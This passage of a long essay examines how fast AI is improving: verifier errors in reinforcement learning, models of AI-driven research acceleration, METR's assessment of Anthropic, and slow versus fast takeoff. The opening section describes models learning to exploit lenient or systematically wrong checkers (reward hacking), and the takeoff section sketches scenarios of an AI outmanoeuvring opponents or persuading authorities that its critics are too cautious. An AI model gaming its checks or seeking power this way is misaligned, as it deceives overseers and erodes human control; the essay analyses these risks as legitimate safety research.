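Random mistakes by a checker do limited damage. If it reverses a random 5% of its verdicts, it passes 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, so training still strongly favours the correct ones. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to exploit them.

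Suppose a model works honestly on 99% of its attempts and gets 30% of those right. On the other 1%, it uses a trick that always gives a wrong answer and always fools the checker. After each round, the lab trains a new model to use honest work and the trick in the same proportions as the attempts that passed. If the model gets no better at honest work, this happens:

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the trick | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are right |
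|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| **1** | 3% | 32% | 29% |
| **2** | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| **3** | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| **4** | 55% | 69% | 13% |

At the start, the checker is wrong about only 1% of attempts. Four rounds later, the model's score has more than doubled, but its real accuracy has fallen by more than half. If the lab estimated c from the checker's scores, it would conclude that the loop was accelerating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this problem in simulations, where the same training record fits both rising and falling accuracy.

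A checker's error rate is also a poor guide to the harm it will do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 prompts. The researchers kept the error rate the same and changed how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The model exploited a wrong answer more when the checker accepted it on more prompts. This didn't happen when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so the cause was learning that carried over between prompts. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

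What a model learns by practising on one problem can help it with another, and a trick can spread in the same way. A lab with limited time should first fix the errors that let a trick work on many tasks.

Better judges delay the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the model with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

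Lenient checkers are a particular risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used deliberately flawed checkers to train 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, while an exact checker scored every attempt in the background. Training with one over-lenient checker lowered the true score in every repeat of the experiment, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and models exploited a second over-lenient checker even more.

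*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey about robots, explains that a correction to a checker can stop working after the next round of training, because training pushes the model towards the cases the checker gets wrong. It recommends scoring the model with other checkers that the model has never trained against. If many attempts pass the training checker but fail the others, the lab should distrust its gains.

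### When AI does the research

AI researchers could change all these numbers by finding a better training method or a more reliable checker. Whether the research loop itself slows down depends mostly on a quantity that Eth and Davidson call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This r differs from the one in the calculation about Naam's argument, which measured how much further progress each advance produces.

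Their simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **2, 6, 18** | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
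| **2, 4, 8** | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| **2, 3, 4.5** | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Progress accelerates |

In the last case, all the doublings would fit within eight months if nothing intervened.

In general, one doubling of efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but there are twice as many AIs to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

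2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This equals 1 when r = 1 and is less than 1 when r is above 1. When people do the research, an r above 1 doesn't cause acceleration by itself, because more efficient software doesn't produce more people.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would fit within three months. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Progress that slows in this way may still be too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

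Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields. The central values were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition estimate, which they consider the most relevant, ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pre-training.

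The strongest objection is that people made all this progress while their computing power was growing fast. If new ideas need large experiments, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weight on labour L and compute K, it is

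pace of progress = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

A negative p means neither can fully replace the other. With p = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, a hundred times as much labour makes progress six times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast. That rules out infinite growth, but a 32-fold speed-up would still fit more than two and a half years of progress into a month.

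The evidence is divided on whether compute would be a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour can readily replace compute in one model of AI research, but not in another, which assumes that researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much software progress may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale, which would be hard to find with small experiments. It also suggests that earlier studies underestimated software progress, which makes an intelligence explosion seem more likely.

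Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that AIs could design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also be informative about much larger models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Eth and Davidson concede that small experiments may become less informative as the gap between them and the best systems grows.

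A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), puts the research loop almost exactly at the threshold. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some essential task, the people doing that task limit the pace of research. And the same chips have to cover more work when AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient.

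Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and the smaller one limits the overall pace. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. By Eth and Davidson's formula, an r of 1.07 would make each doubling take only 4% less time than the last. An r of 0.45 would make each take more than twice as long as the one before, and an r of 2.52 would make each take about a third less time.

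An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The rate was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out shortages of compute for experiments, so 49% is probably too high for an explosion from software alone. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests. For example, a lab could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much progress they make.

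## What the measurements show

No experiment has yet measured the research loop directly, but a fair amount of data shows how fast models have improved since labs began training them to reason. Most of it uses one of two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the time horizon.

### The ECI and the time horizon

A single benchmark is a poor record of progress over several years. Early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and the test tells models apart only for a short period in between. The ECI gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model with ability θ gets roughly this share of a benchmark right:

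σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

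Near the top of a benchmark, a few questions with wrong answer keys can shift a model's score noticeably, because on this curve going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 67%. A gain from 140 to 150 points on the index equals a gain from 130 to 140 only under this formula, and another formula could make the same record look more or less curved. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) also suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that the index may be biased towards straight lines, because people write harder benchmarks as models improve and labs may train towards the benchmarks.

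The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, which is the time a task takes a person. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve on which a model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

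In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 14.5 hours. For 80% success, the task length was about one hour, and extending the same curve to 90% gives about 14 minutes. The experts who set these times have little context for the particular work, according to AI Engineer's account of the method. An employee who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

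Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

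### After the first reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared four records of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves of score against time to each record.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
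|---|---|---|
| **One line** | a + bt | A constant pace |
| **Two lines** | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and to others | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| **Bent line** | a + bt, with at most one bend | A new pace, but no jump |
| **Log-augmented line** | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| **Quadratic** | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount every year |
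| **Power law** | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| **Exponential** | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage every year |
| **Hyperbolic** | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

A more flexible curve will usually fit the past better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. They fitted it to only the early models, measured its prediction error over the next six months, added one more model, and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only models that set a new record and another that used the best score available on each day, which gives a burst of releases less weight. They then left out individual data points to see whether a different curve would perform best.

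Three of the four records showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, no matter how the researchers prepared the data. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of a change.

AI Impacts measures a break in continuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If an index had been rising by 8 points a year and the first reasoning model scored 4 points above the trend line, the jump would equal six months of progress, which is small compared with AlphaGo Zero's ten years. The evidence for any jump is also weaker than the evidence for acceleration, since several curves without a break predicted well on individual records.

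The steeper slope matters more. If progress goes 2.5 times as fast as before, models are a year and a half ahead of the old trend after one year and three years ahead after two, even though no single model has made a large jump. Someone who kept comparing new models with the 2023 line would eventually report a large discontinuity, which would disappear if they updated the line. I would call this a change in slope in a continuous record, perhaps with a small step.

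The cause of the bend is harder to identify. Within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, labs used more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Part of the gain may just be amplification that companies had started to build into their products, since a chat model from early 2024 could also have done better by answering each question many times and taking a vote. The steeper slope fits a training loop in which each model learns from its predecessor's best work, but it would also fit labs spending more on reinforcement learning every few months, with no model learning from an earlier one.

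The three records that show progress speeding up come mostly from programming and mathematics, which labs have targeted and which suit RLVR. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't trained much for such conditions. The result counts slightly against the idea that distillation produces most of the gains, because a distilled model should do better with few attempts as well as with many. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be easy to miss.

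The faster pace might also be temporary. During 2024 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months before. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that this came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which labs could probably not continue at that rate for much more than another year. Progress would then return to the old pace, but models would keep their gains. Two years at the faster rate produce about 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which leaves horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

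### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmark scores can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so METR examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

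*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, says Anthropic gave METR information including figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in different fields, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR had to request material item by item and couldn't try the unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

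METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates, so a factor of two means a lab makes two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. It distinguishes the past rate, the current rate, and the rate the lab would now have without AI. In Park's example with invented data, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold without AI. Progress is then about 3.2 times as fast as in the past (log 9 / log 2), but only twice as fast as it would be without AI (log 9 / log 3).

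The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that this figure is lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

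*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were less sure about messier work. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

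If this means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, Anthropic would still be gaining about 18 points a year without AI. AI would then make its progress about 1.6 times as fast (29/18). That is a substantial effect, but smaller than the headline figure of two, which compares Anthropic's progress with its own past progress.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving away information that could help other developers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

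*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

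All of this evidence concerns the research loop. METR's public figures don't isolate the effect of iterated distillation and amplification, and a lab that had never used it could have produced the same slope.

The training loop might nevertheless explain part of the result. After METR published its report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that each leading lab had sped up only once. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same, but not until late 2025. If coding agents had caused a separate acceleration, the best models overall should by now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

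This is the best alternative explanation available. It fits the lower figure for all developers, and if it is right, METR's main public result is evidence about reinforcement learning. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the large-scale training began some months later. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. METR's staff agree that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, so the dispute is mostly about why the faster pace has lasted.

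### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best recent candidate for a jump. It scored about 161 on AECI, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153. At the earlier rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. In Anthropic's own fit, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

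One unusual model can make a slope very unreliable. When Anthropic assumed the trend changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it assumed the change came with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the old line. That fits better with Mythos Preview being mainly a bigger model than with a sudden improvement in all of Anthropic's methods. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier above Opus. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train it, which is roughly on the long-run trend in training compute for leading models. If he is right, Mythos Preview was about as capable as compute growth would suggest, and it looked like a jump because Anthropic had trained its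 Opus models with less compute.

dprkay suggests something similar, that Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and the later Opus models were well below it. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI, but kept the details private. A larger model and better methods could both have contributed, and without the figures for training compute nobody outside the company can say how much.

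The unreleased models in METR's data make it very hard to maintain that there was one step at Mythos Preview and no change in slope. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single step. When dprkay refitted the same graph with both a jump and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model. The record therefore fits a modest jump followed by faster progress, and the faster progress has the larger effect after less than a year.

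The Opus models have since improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. dprkay thinks Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now distil from Mythos. If so, the benchmarks would reflect distillation, with an expensive model gaining an ability first and a cheaper one following. But, like DeepSeek's small models trained on R1's output, the Opus models would not be continuing the loop.

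### From twice as fast to superintelligence

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but hadn't taken part, set out what the result might imply. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the claim that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to account for all of the extra speed. Suppose that growth in training compute used to provide a share s of all progress. If algorithms now improve x times as fast, then

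overall pace = s + x(1 − s)

A pace of 2 requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast if s is a third, and three times as fast if s is a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

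speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they now do faster. After several months, keeping up the new pace therefore takes even more labour, about ten times as much by Cotra's estimate. This means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than ten ordinary colleagues who have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

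The last step is to suppose that faster progress causes further acceleration. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose the pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Once the pace has doubled, the next two years' worth takes one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and all the later ones together take another three months.

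The results depend heavily on the weight given to labour. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. If doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, this estimate implies a weight for labour of about a quarter instead of a half, since 40^¼ is about 2.5. With a weight of a quarter, a twelvefold productivity gain would make algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast and raise the overall pace to about 1.6 times its original level, if s is a third.

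The staff's reports aren't solid evidence either. The fourfold figure came from an optional poll with 130 responses. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already judged, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

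In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they thought they had been faster. METR (2026) now believes that AI probably does speed up developers, but its later experiment gives only weak evidence of how much. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it was hard to measure the time of people who ran several agents at once.

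Some better evidence supports a large effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though that is still far short of a tenfold increase. Kwa has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which colleagues dispute.

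A stronger objection is that compute could still become a bottleneck later, even though a doubling of the pace rules out the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. The table shows how much labour the Cobb–Douglas formula and Forethought's formula with p = −0.2 each require, as a multiple of the original amount, with compute held fixed. In Forethought's formula, labour can't replace compute as easily.

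| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour needed with Cobb–Douglas | Labour needed with p = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 times** | 6 times | 8 times |
| **5 times** | 25 times | 55 times |
| **10 times** | 100 times | 810 times |
| **20 times** | 400 times | 108,000 times |

At today's speed, the two formulas give almost the same answer, so we can't tell from METR's result which one is right. But the difference between them determines whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off.

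Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes this argument in words. He divides the research loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the other two less. He still thinks that progress may depend on algorithms that work only at large scale. METR reports no foreseeable bottleneck, which counts against this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is still unsure whether an explosion would follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he doesn't think society can handle.

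The public data also don't yet show compounding. METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 is a straight line, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should make it curve upwards. A year of noisy scores isn't enough to rule out a curve, and dprkay suspects there is one, with progress about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently. But dprkay also lists inputs that can't keep growing at their recent rates, such as the tokens each researcher uses and the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning.

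Cotra's extrapolation is useful for working out what follows if the acceleration is real, is mostly due to AI, and compounds. METR has given reasonable evidence that the acceleration is real, but its evidence that AI caused most of it is largely secret. Nobody has yet measured whether the acceleration compounds, and Lambert's and Naam's doubts about the research loop now apply mainly to that assumption.

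The table below shows which loop each finding bears on, and whether it supports smooth progress, fast progress, both or neither.

| Finding | Loop | Smooth or fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Three of four records rise two to three times as fast with reasoning models** | Probably the training loop, mixed with greater use of inference compute | Both, apart from a possible small jump |
| **WeirdML shows no change** | Training loop | Smooth |
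| **Time horizons double every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025** | Probably the training loop | Both |
| **AECI growth is 1.9 times the earlier rate** | Research loop, unless reinforcement learning explains the change | Both |
| **Growth is 1.4 times the earlier rate when all developers are included** | Unclear | Both, but weaker evidence for fast |
| **Mythos Preview is about five months above trend** | Neither, if the cause was a larger model | Neither, because the jump is small and happened once |
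| **Opus models catch up with Mythos** | Distillation, though perhaps not a repeated loop | Fast |
| **Horizons on companies' own work are far below those from benchmarks** | Neither | Neither, since this concerns the level of ability |
| **Extrapolation to superintelligence within a year** | Research loop | Fast, as a forecast rather than a measurement |

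## Whether smooth progress means a slow takeoff

AI progress can be continuous and still go from harmless to overwhelming within a couple of years. Most records of AI progress curve upwards without large jumps. If that continues, weak versions of each dangerous ability should appear before strong ones, which should give people time to adapt if progress is slow enough. But the past rate of progress is a poor guide to how much time they will have if AI is starting to take over the research that determines that rate.

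### A steep curve with no jumps

Tom Davidson's 2023 model shows how progress can be both smooth and fast. Davidson ranks AIs by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He guessed that an AI able to do every job would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. Labs can close this gap with more money, better chips or better software. As AI improves, it speeds up software research and attracts more investment.

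The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, but a toy version shows the effect. Suppose that without AI's help, effective compute would grow tenfold a year, twofold from software and fivefold from chips and spending. Each tenfold increase enables AI to do another 20% of all tasks, including research tasks. If AI does its share of the research instantly, software research becomes 1/(1 − share) times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

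| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed of software research | Months to the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 1.25 times | 11 |
| **40%** | 1.7 times | 10 |
| **60%** | 2.5 times | 8 |
| **80%** | 5 times | 5 |
| **100%** | 10 times | 3 |

The formula doesn't work for the last row, so the table uses a tenfold speed-up, the low end of what Davidson expected from full automation. AI takes just under three years to go from 20% to 100%, close to Davidson's median, and passes through every level in between. Someone who timed the first step and extrapolated would expect the step after full automation to take 11 months instead of three months.

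Full automation makes such a difference because a lab can run many copies of an AI once it has trained it. In one example, a tenth of the hardware that trained the first fully capable AI can run 100 million copies. By then, doubling software efficiency might take four million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as in 2023. The copies could do that work in about two weeks, although the example allows a month.

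Copies can get in each other's way, and experiments need compute. Davidson modelled these bottlenecks with a formula like Forethought's, with p at −0.5. Extra labour can then speed up research at most fourfold if compute has half the weight, or a hundredfold if it has a tenth. Severe enough bottlenecks remove the explosion from the model, while most other changes shift its date but not its shape.

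Davidson's dates have not held up well. He expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034, and AI to be able to do every job around 2043. We also can't use the model to judge whether progress will be smooth, because Davidson assumed that it would be. He accepted that a new technique might improve AI by orders of magnitude within months, but thought the evidence for this was weak. The model does show that smooth progress alone doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

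### The output test in 2026

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. AI's effect on output is still tiny compared with that growth. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 0.6% in less than two weeks. Furman called the signs of productivity gains debatable and not large.

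AI progress and revenue growth can also move in different directions. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, published in November, Patel (2026) asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that AI progress was twice as fast.

None of this rules out a slow takeoff, since a four-year doubling can begin with a fairly ordinary year. Growth of 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% in successive years would double output. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks takeoff will be fast by this test. He expects output to double within a year or less once superintelligence exists, which he thinks is only a few years away. That leaves little time for weaker AI to spread through the economy and double output first.

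If growth is 3% in each year up to 2026, a slow takeoff would then require the growth shown in the table.

| Start of the first one-year doubling | Growth needed before then |
|---|---|
| **January 2028** | 83% in 2027 |
| **January 2029** | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| **January 2030** | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| **January 2031** | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

Kokotajlo's argument is strong if economic growth follows superintelligence quickly. If new factories and robots take another five or ten years to build, the economy has time for a four-year doubling, and the takeoff could count as slow even though superintelligence came early.

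A small difference in AI's growth rate can also decide whether takeoff counts as slow or fast. Consider the simple case in which AI output is added to human output, with Furman's 0.6% as a generous estimate of AI's present share. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins around the middle of 2031 and takeoff just qualifies as slow. If it quadruples every year, the doubling begins early in 2030 and takeoff is fast. A government that could cope with the slow case could probably cope with the fast one too.

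### Whether GDP is the right measure

Kokotajlo also objects to measuring takeoff by output at all. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, and this could come years before growth picks up. To accelerate the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and taking over a government might be quicker. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace many workers, but a political faction could afford its advice. An AI might also gain power without fighting anyone if it can persuade the authorities that the people warning about it are too cautious.

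He gives an example of each way the test could mislead. In the first, a government and a technology company pool their computers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is so expensive that output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. In the second, companies take years to adopt new technology. Weaker AI is already profitable, there have been several alarming accidents and everybody is worried, but growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff counts as fast, although people had plenty of warning.

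Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output seemed to be on much the same trend as in antiquity. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual in the right countries. The population of what is now the UK grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, compared with 0.09% for the world, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even at 0.14% a year, a population doubles in 500 years, which is much faster than the world had grown over the previous few thousand.

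The numbers are rough, and the commenter was open to being wrong about them. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the history supported him less than he had thought. He still expected a good deal of upheaval before it showed in the growth figures.

The test is easier to defend if we don't use it to measure danger. It checks Christiano's 2018 prediction that weaker AI would transform the economy before stronger AI arrived, and people can verify the answer against published statistics. Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by the state of the world just before the point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether many different AIs and projects exist, how worried people are, and how strange things have become. He admits these are matters of judgement.

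Late 2026 looks slower by Kokotajlo's criteria than by the growth figures. Several labs are close to the frontier, and there has been at least one widely noticed warning. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano argued that AI had fuelled more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade. He said many people found this extremely alarming, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. This warning came while AI was adding 0.6% to GDP, which is evidence for Kokotajlo's view of GDP as a measure.

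### Where Christiano stands now

Christiano joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026 and serves on its Safety and Security Committee. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. The reasons he gives for them in public are the surge in mathematics and METR's finding about Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell what he has learned on the board.

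Christiano's forecasts have changed quickly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the chance that people would lose control of AI. In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described takeover within three years as something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he gave Patel two more figures.

| When | Event | Chance | Condition |
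|---|---|---|---|
| **9 September** | Loss of control within one year | 4% | None |
| **9 September** | Loss of control within three years | 15% | None |
| **Early November** | AI takeover within three years | About 50% | Development continues as fast as possible |
| **16 November** | AI takeover within one year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | None |
| **16 November** | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Nobody slows down |

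The three-year figures of 15% and 50% aren't directly comparable, because the September estimate allows for a slowdown. The one-year figures are easier to compare, and the later one is more than twice the earlier one.

In an earlier online discussion, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%, and gave 10–20% to the stranger world Yudkowsky imagined. The new one-in-three estimate is about ability within a single year, whereas the 30% was about output and covered any date. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, output will almost certainly not have doubled over four years beforehand, so the takeoff would be fast unless growth then took years to respond. Superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 would probably count as fast too, so the new forecast implies a chance of fast takeoff well above 30% if nobody slows down.

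Christiano seems to have changed his mind about speed but not continuity. In the earlier discussion, he predicted that AI would improve fairly continuously and predictably, but said he was not predicting that risk would emerge gradually. The explosion he described in November comes from the research loop, which can speed up rapidly without any jump.

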